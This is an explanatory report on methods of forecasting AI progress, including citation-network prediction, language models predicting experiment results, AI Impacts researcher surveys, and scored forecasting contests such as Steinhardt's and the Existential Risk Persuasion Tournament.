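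The popularity of concepts also explains much of the success. A simple method that added together the number of links each concept already had outperformed some of the machine-learning methods. The best-connected concepts include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also general phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result". Predicting that researchers will eventually mention a new technique in the same abstract as "real world" is not very informative.

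Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not predict new concepts or how important a new link will be. It could not have predicted the transformer in 2016, because the concept did not exist yet. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), does predict which pairs of concepts will have high impact. It reached an AUC of 94.8% on data for 2019, but it too is limited to existing concepts.

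### Can language models predict results?

Language models can predict from a description of an idea whether it will work, which counts of papers or links can't do. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that the models outperformed specialists and were right more often when their confidence was high.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had performed better in experiments. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, which Wen and colleagues equate with guessing. That comparison somewhat understates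 GPT-4.1's performance, because they marked an answer wrong if it changed when the ideas swapped places, and random guessing would score only about 25% under that rule.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with researchers on 45 pairs about language processing. The system was right on 64.4% of them and the majority vote of five specialists on 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. When they counted only the best specialist in each topic, the difference shrank to two pairs. The finding that experts do little better than chance on ideas in their own field is more striking than the system's lead, and it fits the poor record of dated expert forecasts in Japan.

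A more recent paper, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models could predict how large an effect would be. Language models proposed 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, and five frontier models predicted the score for each change before the researchers ran it. Predictions from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results and were right about whether a change would help or harm in 82% of cases. Under a simple statistical assumption, always choosing the idea the model rated highest from a large set would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, and image tasks were the hardest to predict.

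All five models underestimated the large changes. An uncertain forecaster is right to be somewhat cautious and expect most ideas to have modest effects. But this caution is a drawback in horizon scanning, which aims to find the rare large effects.

Models appear to predict research results better when they can learn from past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experimental records and found that lessons from past experiments clearly improved a model's ranking of new ones, often by more than switching models did. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on past outcomes match or beat frontier models at this kind of task. Companies with large private archives of experiments should therefore predict better than outsiders who have only the published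 results.

These tests cover ideas that somebody has already written down and can score soon after a trial run. They don't measure which ideas will still work at a thousand times the scale or whether anyone will pay to find out, which a policymaker looking several years ahead needs to know.

### Four techniques in hindsight

Four techniques underlie much of today's AI. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and lets each word draw on all the others. Learning from human feedback adjusts a model according to which of its outputs people prefer. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. In step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table lists the dates when someone looking for early signs could have noticed each technique.

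| Technique | First paper | First striking demo | Mass product | Similar signal that led to little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017, for translation | February 2019, GPT-2 writes coherent stories | November 2022, ChatGPT | Capsule networks, October 2017 |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017, for games and simulated robots | June 2017, a simulated robot does a backflip | November 2022, ChatGPT | Training by debate before a human judge, May 2018 |
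| Diffusion image models | March 2015, small images | April 2022, DALL-E 2 | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | Glow, a rival image generator, July 2018 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | January 2022, worked examples in the prompt | June 2022, Minerva solves half of a set of competition mathematics problems | September 2024, o1-preview | Differentiable neural computer, October 2016 |

The choice of first paper is debatable, because each technique had forerunners. Researchers had used a form of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014.

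In June 2017 a paper reported that the transformer beat earlier systems at translating English into German after three and a half days of training on eight chips. But Facebook had announced a fast translation network of a different design a month before, and neither paper gave a reason to expect chatbots. The evidence improved in October 2018, when Google's BERT, also a transformer, set records on eleven language tasks. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable stories, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. By then someone following this research had good grounds to expect capable text generators, almost four years before ChatGPT.

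The backflip demo was less informative. It showed that about 900 human judgements could teach a simulated robot something that is hard to specify in code, but a reader had to extrapolate a long way from that to conversation. The clear sign came in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

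Diffusion took the longest. For about five years after the 2015 paper, GANs produced better pictures, so anyone scanning for early signs who ignored diffusion was following the evidence. The 2018 cluster forecast put GANs at the top, a busy topic that was about to lose its leading role. In May 2021, eleven months before DALL-E 2, OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, which would have made an excellent trigger.

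"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (January 2022) showed that putting worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt helps large models solve word problems but does little for small ones. A reader looking for early signs could have concluded that the benefit would grow with model size. OpenAI later trained models by trial and error to reason at length. It released the first of these, o1-preview, without publishing the full method.

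The failed signals in the last column looked promising for similar reasons. Capsule networks came from the group of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Glow could add a smile to a photographed face. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer planned routes on the London Underground. Training by debate had a clear purpose, though it has remained mostly a research topic. Repeated wins on new tasks, and gains that continued as models grew, would have separated the successes from these failures better than a famous laboratory or an attractive demo did.

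A scanner should use this rule with caution because it comes from four techniques already known to have succeeded. The table cannot show how many others passed the same test and then faded. In all four cases, more than a year passed between the first paper and a mass product, with intervals ranging from under three years to more than seven. However, the time available after a convincing result was sometimes less than a year.

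### What demos and products add, and how they mislead

A demo shows that a system has done something at least once, and a minister can understand it without reading a paper. A product is stronger evidence, because it has to work for many people at a price somebody will pay. Both can still mislead. For example, few users noticed when Google's search engine began using BERT, a new kind of AI, to interpret their queries in October 2019.

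The most common problem is that developers show selected examples. The best-known GPT-2 sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten tries. OpenAI said so beside the text, but many people who shared the story left this out. In December 2023, a Google video appeared to show its Gemini model following a person's drawings and gestures live. Google had used still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays before the model's responses.

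Human help can be harder to detect. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings in a convincing voice. A year later Google told the *New York Times* that people started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the software started. Duplex worked, but a labour ministry that judged it by the demo alone would have underestimated how long such calls would still need staff.

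A company may also show a demo without disclosing what it cost to run. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, using about 172 times as much computing power as a cheaper run that scored 75.7%. OpenAI asked the organisers not to publish the cost of the expensive run. The version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 was different and scored lower. Computing costs tend to fall, so such a result is good evidence of what might become affordable later, but poor evidence of what an ordinary user can do now.

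Scanners would catch most of these errors if they asked how many attempts the demo took, what people did behind the scenes, how much each task cost and whether outsiders can repeat the result.

### When laboratories stop publishing

Every method that relies on papers depends on laboratories publishing their work. In Klavans and colleagues' AI list for 2018, Google's parent company Alphabet was the most active institution in three of the ten clusters, and Microsoft in one. If such a company stops publishing, the cluster shrinks even though the research continues, and growth models show a decline.

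Laboratories already withhold some details of their models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave test scores but not the model's size, design, training data or computing power. The think tank CFG, in its commentary on o1, *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, describes such algorithmic secrets as closely guarded and expects some laboratories to pull ahead as a result. Without the method, an outsider can measure what a model does but cannot tell how easily a rival or a hostile state could copy it. Outsiders learned this quickly for o1 because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for a comparable model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. People looking for early signs cannot count on a competitor to do this every time.

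Holding back a finished model causes a different error, because the public record then understates what exists. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. When ChatGPT came out that November, OpenAI already had a considerably better model, so an analyst who judged the state of the art from ChatGPT underestimated it.

Governments can recover some of this information by getting access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says it has priority access to top models. Analysts outside government must rely on indirect signs such as chip purchases, job adverts and staff departures. Neither approach replaces the open literature, in which thousands of researchers used to check one another's results.

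### A government-facing scan beyond scaling

In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a scan of techniques that might shape the next generation of AI systems. Its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) identified 15 approaches, including new model designs, training methods and hardware, according to Horton (2026) in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*.

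CETaS assessed how each approach could help with current weaknesses in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality, rather than ranking the approaches by how many papers they attract. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a study by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the AI Security Institute, had listed the same four limitations as of September 2025. Linking an approach to a weakness gives an official a reason to care about it, which a growth score does not. However, the list of weaknesses dates quickly, and the AI proofs of 2026 have already made low originality a less safe assumption.

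The report expects progress to come from combinations of approaches, especially in post-training, tool use and system design, and access to large-scale computing to remain a key difference between countries. It also warns that developers have optimised current methods so heavily that newer ones may appear worse than they are. Diffusion models trailed GANs for years before overtaking them, which supports that warning. But the record of the transformer's challengers is a reason for caution about newer methods. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a 2025 survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the ten best models on any major benchmark, although designs that mix transformers with other components are spreading.

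CRA, an American association of computing researchers, had published a similar list a year earlier. Its *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes six paradigms that might define the next generation of research, and dates the current one to a shift about 15 years before. If such shifts are that rare, most candidates on either list will not become the dominant paradigm. A forecast that progress will come from some mixture of 15 approaches is also hard to prove wrong, as are the broadly worded topics in Japan's surveys.

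The recommendations are more useful than the list. CETaS wants a standing group of specialists from several disciplines to assess AI for national security, and secure channels for laboratories to share information with government. Both would help with the problem of unpublished work. It also recommends broader technical skills, secure facilities for testing advanced systems, shared access to new hardware and faster adoption. CETaS meets government and industry partners every quarter (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, *Emerging Technology Trends to Watch in 2026*, 2026), so it can reach the people who would have to act on these recommendations.

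CETaS also expects automated AI research to let laboratories pursue many more approaches at once. Bansal and colleagues report that AI agents already run machine-learning experiments from start to finish. Even before they could, the number of AI papers was doubling about every 23 months, by Krenn and colleagues' count. A standing assessment group could not keep up with all of this work, but it could choose, for each of the 15 approaches, an event that would trigger a closer look. For a rival to the transformer, an obvious trigger would be the first time a model built on it ranks among the ten best on a major benchmark.

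## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to today

A government that wants to know what AI will be able to do can also ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed them four times since 2016 with almost unchanged questions. Unlike in Japan's surveys, respondents give probabilities, which makes at least a rough check of their calibration possible.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, described the 2023 results, and a fuller version appeared in a journal under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).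 A fourth round followed in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The surveys' two best-known questions are when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The surveys call the second milestone full automation of labour. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

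| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between those last two surveys. The researchers changed their forecasts after the public had seen the new models, so the survey is a poor early warning but a useful record of how experts reacted.

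### From answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Software then finds the smooth rising curve, from a family called gamma distributions, that comes closest to the three points. The survey team averages everyone's curves, year by year:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

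An average of this kind can describe a view that no respondent holds. If half of the respondents give a 90% chance that machines will manage a task by 2040 and the other half give 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2040. The real answers are not quite so divided, but they are very spread out. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, combining the two main questions, and found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048.

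Adamczewski also found faults in the curve-fitting. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, and in one case it turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. More than 15% of the curves fitted very badly. Replacing them with more flexible curves made almost no difference to the overall result, because most of the others fitted well enough. Combining the two questions and taking the median respondent instead of the average made larger differences. With those changes, the date for a 50% chance becomes 2073. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, so 2073 is no more authoritative than 2047.

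### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys ask for dates in two forms, and each respondent sees only one of them, chosen at random. The fixed-probability form names a probability and asks for the number of years. The fixed-year form names a number of years and asks for the probability. These were the median answers in 2023 about every task, from Adamczewski's reanalysis:

| Form | Question | Median answers |
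|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed year | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 10%, 30% and 50% |

People asked to name a year thought there was an even chance within 20 years, while people given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The two groups should roughly agree, because both were giving points on the same curve. After curve-fitting, the 50% points are 17 and 34 years away, in 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both forms of the question equal weight. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-year form produced later dates in all three surveys up to 2023, and they do not know which form is more accurate.

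This gap is larger than the 13-year shift, but it doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys used the same mix of question forms. Even the later of the two answers in 2023, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined answer in 2022, at 37. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual effect of framing at 10 to 15 years.

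### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. Yet the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, and the 2024 dates are still 56 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any respondent was inconsistent.

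Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing one. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may inadvertently predict when employers will adopt the machines. The order of the questions also differs. Before giving a date for every occupation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last.

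The last of these differences seems the most likely to matter. Somebody who has just named the job they think hardest to automate will probably date full automation by that job, whereas "every task" is easy to read as "tasks in general". Many respondents evidently regarded work like their own as the hardest to automate. In 2023 they most often named computing and mathematical occupations. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected the automation of AI research itself to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

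Between 2022 and 2023 the expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations, a drop of a little over a third in each case. Separate groups of respondents gave the two sets of forecasts, which differed by decades but shortened by about the same proportion. The change between surveys therefore deserves more trust than any single date.

Most readers see only one of the dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, 2047, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. A minister briefed from this literature would probably not learn about the later date, 2116.

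### Eight milestones in December 2026

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, which are more useful for checking the forecasts. This table shows the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance that each task would be feasible.

| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Late: robots fold clothes, but usually more slowly |
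| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2016 | About 2022 | Late: no public demonstration |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Met by early 2023 |
| Replace truck drivers | 2016 | 2027 | Unmet: driverless trucks on a few routes |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Unmet |
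| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2023 | 2042 | Largely met in 2025, when a conference accepted an AI-written paper with light human editing |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI |

In the 2023 survey, respondents thought an even chance of AI solving such a mathematics problem was 27 years away, but it took three. They had already seen GPT-4 when they answered. They also got the order wrong, since they expected a machine to wire a house ten years before it solved such a problem. Japan's experts made a similar mistake in 2019 about the order of unstaffed factories and natural conversation. A labour ministry that planned from the 2023 survey would have worried about electricians first and considered mathematicians too late.

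The two largest forecasting errors in the table concern research, the respondents' own kind of work. People may be more aware of the difficulties in work they do themselves, which would also help explain why so many respondents expected computing and mathematical jobs to be among the last automated. Eight milestones chosen with hindsight cannot prove this. StarCraft also shows that AI can take longer than forecast to master tasks done on a screen.

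It is easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early, because the surveys count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore shows that later forecasts for that task were wrong, but the absence of a StarCraft player that works from video doesn't show that earlier forecasts for that one were. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 using data from the game's own interface rather than video, and the company then moved on. Perhaps a laboratory could have met the milestone on time but had no reason to try.

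These forecasts are also a weak test of calibration because many of the successes share a cause. In 2016 respondents gave at least even odds that 20 of 32 milestones would be feasible within ten years, so by the middle of 2026. Most of those that involve language arrived in time, but largely through one development, the large language model, so a dozen early successes may amount to little more than one surprise. Respondents also did not foresee that development. By 2023 they had moved 15 of the 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 to later dates, shortly before models overtook many of them.

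### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

In the survey's best-known result about risk, the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Critics often suspect that this figure is inflated because people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered everyone $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI.

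That answers the suspicion about risk well, but it does less to defend the dates. In 2023, the team found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. According to Portfolio.hu, the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws on. Those researchers know about unreleased models and planned training runs, so the survey has the same gap as Japan's panels and the systems that count papers.

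Forecasts also vary by where respondents studied. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task within 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it within 74. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia still expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else, and they were somewhat less likely to reply to the survey. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast slightly earlier.

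The surveys ask each question in several ways because answers are known to change with the framing, and they report the differences. This makes results comparable from one survey to the next, but an average of two conflicting answers may still be wrong.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because researchers know how AI works but few have practised forecasting. Studies of political experts have found their forecasts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. In 2017 Grace and colleagues replied that technical progress is often more regular than politics and that averaging many guesses cancels some of the errors. By 2025 they were more cautious and saw signs that their respondents were not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. Averaging cannot remove an error that most respondents share, as the mathematics forecast shows.

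AI Impacts makes a more modest case for the surveys, arguing that every policy already depends on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated assumptions. Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer analysis, rather than acting on the exact figures. This is a fair reason to run the surveys, but not to use 2042 as a planning date, especially now that other methods exist, including panels whose answers are later scored.

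The nearer forecasts have been more practical. *AI Horizon Scanning*, a white paper from the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE, was one of the 20 works that Adamczewski checked. It left out both headline dates and cited only the forecasts that by 2028 AI would probably be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can now do both tasks, so an official who had relied on these forecasts would have prepared for the right abilities, but slightly too late.

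## Forecasting contests with scored answers

Forecasting contests reward accuracy, which surveys of researchers do not. The organisers compare every answer with the outcome, rank the entrants and often pay the most accurate. Several contests since 2021 have included questions about AI, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to show which entrants were wrong and by how much. Most underestimated how well AI systems would perform, especially on language and mathematics.

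### From question to score

*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) divides forecasting into three steps: defining a question with clear resolution criteria, submitting a number, and checking whose number was best. The resolution criteria fix the date, the evidence and what will count as a yes. For example, in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025 (they were asked for a year, which is simplified here to yes or no). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

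The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(p − o)² = (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Had no AI system reached the standard, the same forecast would have scored 0.0005. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Organisers average the scores over many questions, so one bad miss does not ruin a good forecaster's result. Some contests add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so scores from different contests may not be comparable.

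Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30.

The Brier score distinguishes less well between forecasters who all thought an event unlikely. Experts in the 2022 contest gave the olympiad result an 8.6% chance, almost four times the other group's 2.3%, but still scored 0.84. A government might well prepare for an 8.6% chance but ignore a 2.3% one.

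The method's reputation comes mainly from a tournament on geopolitics and economics that IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind FUSE, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Even 300 days is shorter than the horizons of more than a year that this report covers.

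### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two best-known benchmarks are MATH, which has competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, gives the results for the second year. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) reports a MATH score of 90% in June 2024. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

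| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | About 90% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% (as of July 2022) | 86.4% |

Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high, but AI systems almost reached that score in 2022. On both benchmarks, the 2022 result fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely to contain it.

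The first MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google announced its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The results for later years are therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated progress than the first result is. They did not underestimate progress on every benchmark. The result for video recognition was only slightly above the forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and the result for recognising images altered to fool the system was below it (66.6% against 70.4%).

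The entrants may not have tried very hard. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the best score would pass 50% by 2026.

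Forecasts made the following summer for June 2023 were much better. Steinhardt's own were close on both benchmarks, and the combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly closer. Only Hypermind's entrants were far too low again, on MMLU. Two results are weak evidence, but one-year forecasts for 2025 show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a median forecast of 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath with a result of 40.7%. On simple computer tasks the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench the forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters seem able to project a trend a year ahead once they have seen it. In 2021 MATH was new and had almost no trend to project, and people scanning for new capabilities are usually in the same position.

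### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally debated in mixed teams and forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. The organisers also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

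By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
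| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Part of the reason was ignorance of what AI could already do. In the first stage, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, which Steinhardt attributes to their not knowing about the Minerva model. Organisers can easily correct this kind of error by briefing entrants.

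Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

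The tournament also compared its forecasts with simple rules, a check Muehlhauser found missing from older forecasts. Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. It did slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so judgement may still help when a trend breaks.

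### LEAP, and forecasts of adoption

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Because LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, it can track who changes their mind, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, which have new respondents each time.

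In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most people changed their forecasts little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

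The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a 50% chance that they would agree by 2050. Together these give roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would overstate the result. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although in 2022 superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than experts.

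One of the panel's short-range forecasts already looks like another underestimate. The panel predicted how long a task, on METR's time-horizon measure, a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, only 18 minutes below the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left. Forecasting firms and individuals have also guessed too low, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose January forecast of time horizons looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

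Later surveys in the series have turned to the consequences of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic decline and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, whose forecasts about possible benefits of rapid progress, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy, can be scored only if that progress happens.

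LEAP's experts also expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, and to use 7% of US electricity, up from 1%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. A single laboratory's success can settle a capability forecast, such as whether a model can pass a test, but wider use also depends on customers, permits, training and power stations. The tournament's climate forecasts were too high on questions about wider use, and the driverless trucks that researchers expected by 2027 run on only a few routes. This evidence is indirect because the 2030 forecasts of AI use are still open. But a ministry that moved every AI forecast earlier because experts had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark might prepare for mass redundancies years too soon.

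### Cosmic Bazaar and Foretell

The British government brought the method into the civil service in April 2020, when it opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials. A year later *The Economist* reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. These figures show that officials were willing to take part, but not whether the forecasts changed any minister's decisions.

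The American counterpart began in 2020 as Foretell, a public platform run by CSET, the Georgetown centre that also forecast research growth. CSET aimed to break broad policy questions into measurable indicators whose outcomes would be known sooner. Foretell later became INFER, which now belongs to the research organisation RAND. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, one of the platform's best forecasters, recalls that a group there correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While forecasting, Heim also noticed the growing importance of computing power before Nvidia's share price reflected it, and he went on to advise on AI policy and export controls. The most concrete influence that Heim describes is therefore forecasting's effect on the expertise of at least one policy analyst, rather than an official's use of a forecast.

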